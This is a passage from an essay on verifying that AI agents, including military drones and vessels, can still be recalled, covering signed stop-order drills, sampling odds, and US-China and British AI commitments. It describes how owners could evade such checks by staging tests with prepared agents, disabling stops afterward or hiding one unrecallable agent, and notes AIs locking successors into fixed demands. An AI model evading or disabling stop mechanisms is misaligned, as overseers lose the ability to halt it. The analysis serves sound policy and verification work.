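Stronger guarantees can require more checking. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs programs that renegotiate whenever their original choices would clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this can ensure that each agent does at least as well as if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. But each side has to verify how the other's program would have responded to commitments that nobody made. Without that check, an agent might fear that offering to renegotiate would encourage the other side to demand more.

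Slow verification can also lead to the clashes that make commitment races dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either has verified that the other has done so.

### What rivals could inspect

Rivals who agree to keep their agents recallable can prove they have done so more easily than an owner can prove that its agent cannot be recalled, because they can demonstrate a working stop. Inspectors could examine the control program that receives stop orders and the public key it uses to check them. They could also read the records of past drills, call the key holders at night to see whether they answer, and time how long an agent takes to halt.

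Testing a random sample would show whether the stop works across a fleet. If a tenth of an owner's 10,000 agents had no working stop, 30 random tests would miss the problem only about 4% of the time. If only 1% lacked one, inspectors would need about 300 tests for similar confidence. But if the owner had disabled the stop on just one agent, 300 tests would have a 3% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore support an agreement about ordinary commercial agents, but it will do little to reassure a rival that fears one hidden weapon.

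Demonstrating recall also gives rivals information. A rival that watches a drone stop may learn which frequencies it uses, how many people must approve the order, and how long it waits without a signal before turning home, and therefore how long to jam it. A navy that proves its recall works 99% of the time also shows its opponent that it is safe to hold course. Owners in a confrontation would therefore have reason to refuse inspection even if they fully intended to keep recall.

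The signing key can stay secret. An inspector chooses a random agent in service and supplies a nonce. The owner's key holders sign a stop order that includes the nonce, and the inspector checks the signature and watches the agent halt. This proves that the owner can produce a valid order and that the agent obeys it.

A neutral body could run the test and report only whether the agent passed, which would keep the frequencies and timings secret. But the more the owner conceals, the easier it is to stage the test with a specially prepared agent. To prevent this, the owner could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the control program beforehand. The inspector would then compare it with the software on the chosen agent, without publishing the code. Even an honest test proves only that recall worked that day. The owner could delete the stop function afterward, so inspectors would have to return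 without warning.

Each side may also hesitate to disclose first, since it would expose its own system and might get nothing in return. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* examines devices that disclose private information only under agreed conditions. It gives examples where these devices make an efficient agreement possible but unconditional disclosure does not. A neutral inspector could do this by holding both sides' results and releasing them together. However, the paper's devices are abstract, and the inspector would be a tempting target for spies.

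Rivals might find it easier to agree first on overrides for malfunctions. South does not want to be rammed by a malfunctioning North vessel, and North has the same concern about South's vessels, so both navies gain if each can stop its own. They could agree to keep overrides for that purpose, with a third party confirming the fault, and settle their dispute over who yields later.

### What governments have promised

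In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the decision to launch but doesn't require that missiles be recallable afterwards, and American missiles never have been.

The two countries went somewhat further at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the plans. Such a channel could carry a warning that a vessel had malfunctioned, but it wouldn't let the other side verify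 the warning.

In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As reported, this agreement also concerns the start of an operation, so a commander could approve the launch of a swarm that nobody can call back and still comply. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

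Britain's proposed Manchester Compact comes closer to recall. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in" and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. The announcement does not specify what the experts would test, or whether stepping in includes the power to stop a system. The compact is aimed at developers whose systems go wrong and does not address the case of two armed forces that each want the other to back down.

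Britain hopes to secure agreement on the proposed compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. If those standards required developers to stop randomly chosen agents in front of an inspector, other governments could check whether developers are still able to stop their agents.
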